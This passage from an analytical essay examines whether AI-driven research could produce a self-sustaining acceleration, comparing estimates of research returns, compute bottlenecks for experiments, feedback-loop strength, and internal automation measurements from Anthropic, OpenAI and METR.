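Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative effort makes the software about 2.1 times as efficient. That is barely more than the twofold gain that would keep growth steady.

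Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Eth and Davidson, and Davidson and Houlden, made theirs for the research organisation Forethought. Ho and Whitfill made theirs for Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
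| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Various | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Whether the value exceeds 1 also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts staff and gets a ratio of 1.07. If research effort had instead grown as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, the ratio would be about 0.77.

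A more serious problem is that some efficiency gains appear only in larger models, as Gundlach and colleagues found. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain, or roughly 9% a year, was independent of scale. If the scale-independent gains were the only ones to continue once the hardware stopped growing, the return to research would be about 0.1, far too low for acceleration.

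In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that extrapolation. Laboratories may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. If they had to work with fixed hardware, they might look for different improvements and find more of them.

Tadepalli adds a second requirement, that AI's capability improve along with its efficiency. In the simple model, enough copies of a weak AI system can do the work of a strong one, which is implausible in research. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same supply of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

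Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows using METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time. The central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, so efficiency is the more likely limit.

Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an acceleration. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which may be the largest obstacle.

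### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

In the simple model, better software is equivalent to having more of every input, including chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research labor and experiments as separate inputs. In their model, better software supplies more AI researchers, but the hardware for experiments stays fixed.

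The outcome then depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, and acceleration is possible whenever λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, experiments eventually limit progress, no matter how many AI researchers are working. Acceleration would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

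If the elasticity is exactly 1, only the share of research effort spent on thinking counts towards the return. If experiments make up 80% of research effort, roughly their share of the cost in METR's speedrun tests, λ/β would have to exceed 5 for self-improvement to compound. None of the estimates in the table is that high. If experiments made up only half of research effort, λ/β would still have to exceed 2.

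Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, so thinking and compute look like good substitutes.

But the laboratories' models also grew much larger. A second version of the analysis counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of total compute. Each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, more thinking can hardly replace experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the models.

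The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine instead of a third. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change over time could badly distort the second estimate.

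People who doubt that experiments are a bottleneck argue that good researchers need fewer of them, because they choose them carefully and learn from small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. Sceptics of this argument answer that ideas eventually need tests that use a lot of compute. Whitfill and Wu also point out that getting better at extrapolation once doesn't change the condition for acceleration, because the benefit doesn't grow as models get larger. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large tests from small ones.

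Architecture searches offer some support to both sides. Among ASI-Arch's successful designs, higher benchmark scores on small models did not predict higher scores on larger ones, but training loss was a more useful predictor. A search that learned which small-scale tests predict performance at larger scale could do more with the same hardware.

The dispute also affects the 1% saving, which allows about 1% more tests only if the tests stay the same size. If the laboratory uses the saving to train a more capable model and then runs its tests at that model's full scale, the number of tests doesn't rise.

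### How strong the whole loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- the return to research
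- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index
- the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7

They put the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last number at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which then produces the next doubling of efficiency. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

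The observed increase in productivity seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold increase.

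Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point. For example, if the second doubling in productivity came with the last five points, each of those points added about 14%.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge. It comes from the staff's own judgement, and making people more productive doesn't give them more compute for experiments. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Estimates of software progress vary even more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate about 1.5-fold a year for small models, while Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole training process is tenfold.

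The next table repeats the calculation with these alternatives, assuming that research inputs triple each year. A value above 1 means the loop sustains itself.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Research 4 times as productive | 2 times | 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3-fold | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 10-fold | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Most combinations of estimates fall well short of the threshold, but the highest pair passes it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

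Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the second number without asking staff. Older data imply that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. If the figure is 30%, laboratories would have to spend just over half of their research budget on running AI models for one extra point to raise total research effort by 15%. If it is 15%, even the entire budget would not be enough. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues found no figure for the share of total research spending.

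The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the formula above, with software efficiency tripling each year, that corresponds to research becoming 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points, which is much closer to the lower survey answers than to the fourfold figure.

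In a later post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel doesn't remove the problem. More agents can solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. λ would then be low when the extra effort goes into width. The shrinking gains from repeated sampling on circle packing partly fit this pattern.

### Measurements from inside the laboratories

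Anthropic's published R&D Automation Index directly measures how much of the company's research AI carries out, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area.

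Anthropic started the index with about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records for July, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The result would be too high if Claude's ratings overstated its contribution.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. The remaining work can also become a bottleneck. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

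OpenAI's figures show a similarly steep rise in use. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the daily cost of coding agents for the median OpenAI researcher rises from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The chart does not measure research output, and spending would rise in the same way if each improvement needed more agents than the last.

The best evidence on output comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

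METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it. However, the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that the analysis relies on private data and Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

If METR is right, the feedback is already large, but it may not be strong enough to sustain itself. In the growth model, a loop with half the required strength eventually doubles the pace of progress, as long as hardware keeps growing. A self-sustaining loop would also double the pace early on, so a single measurement can't distinguish between them. If the pace kept rising while hardware grew at a steady rate, that would be evidence for the self-sustaining loop.

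Faster progress can also have other causes. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, long before AI led a noticeable share of Anthropic's research.

METR's findings weaken Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, at least for this one company. His argument about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain costs more than the last. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, suddenly and after years of poor results, because both fields reward working persistently through many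 easy opportunities. If he is right, λ could rise quickly with the next models, and estimates from past growth would be too low.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Paul Christiano updated their forecasts after METR's report, and that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon. These revisions respond to METR's findings, so they are not separate evidence that an acceleration is under way.

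### The contribution of population-based search

None of these measurements separates population-based search from other uses of AI in research. The Automation Index measures how much of a task Claude carries out, whatever method it uses. METR attributes the speedup at Anthropic mainly to AI that assists researchers, and found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Autonomous search is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the acceleration there.

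If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year, AlphaEvolve's published saving of 1% is worth about three days of ordinary progress. Matching a full year's progress would take about 109 such savings in succession, or roughly two a week. Google may have found many more savings that it hasn't published, and this comparison leaves out the engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saves.

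Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes little compute, as in making existing models run more efficiently, and less in designing architectures. They warn that growth could therefore speed up only temporarily. Suppose half of the compute used in training goes to operations that search can improve, and half to parts that it can't. Making the first half ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient. A further tenfold improvement would add only 9%. Progress would then depend on the other half, and if that half consists of architectures and training recipes, each test requires a training run.
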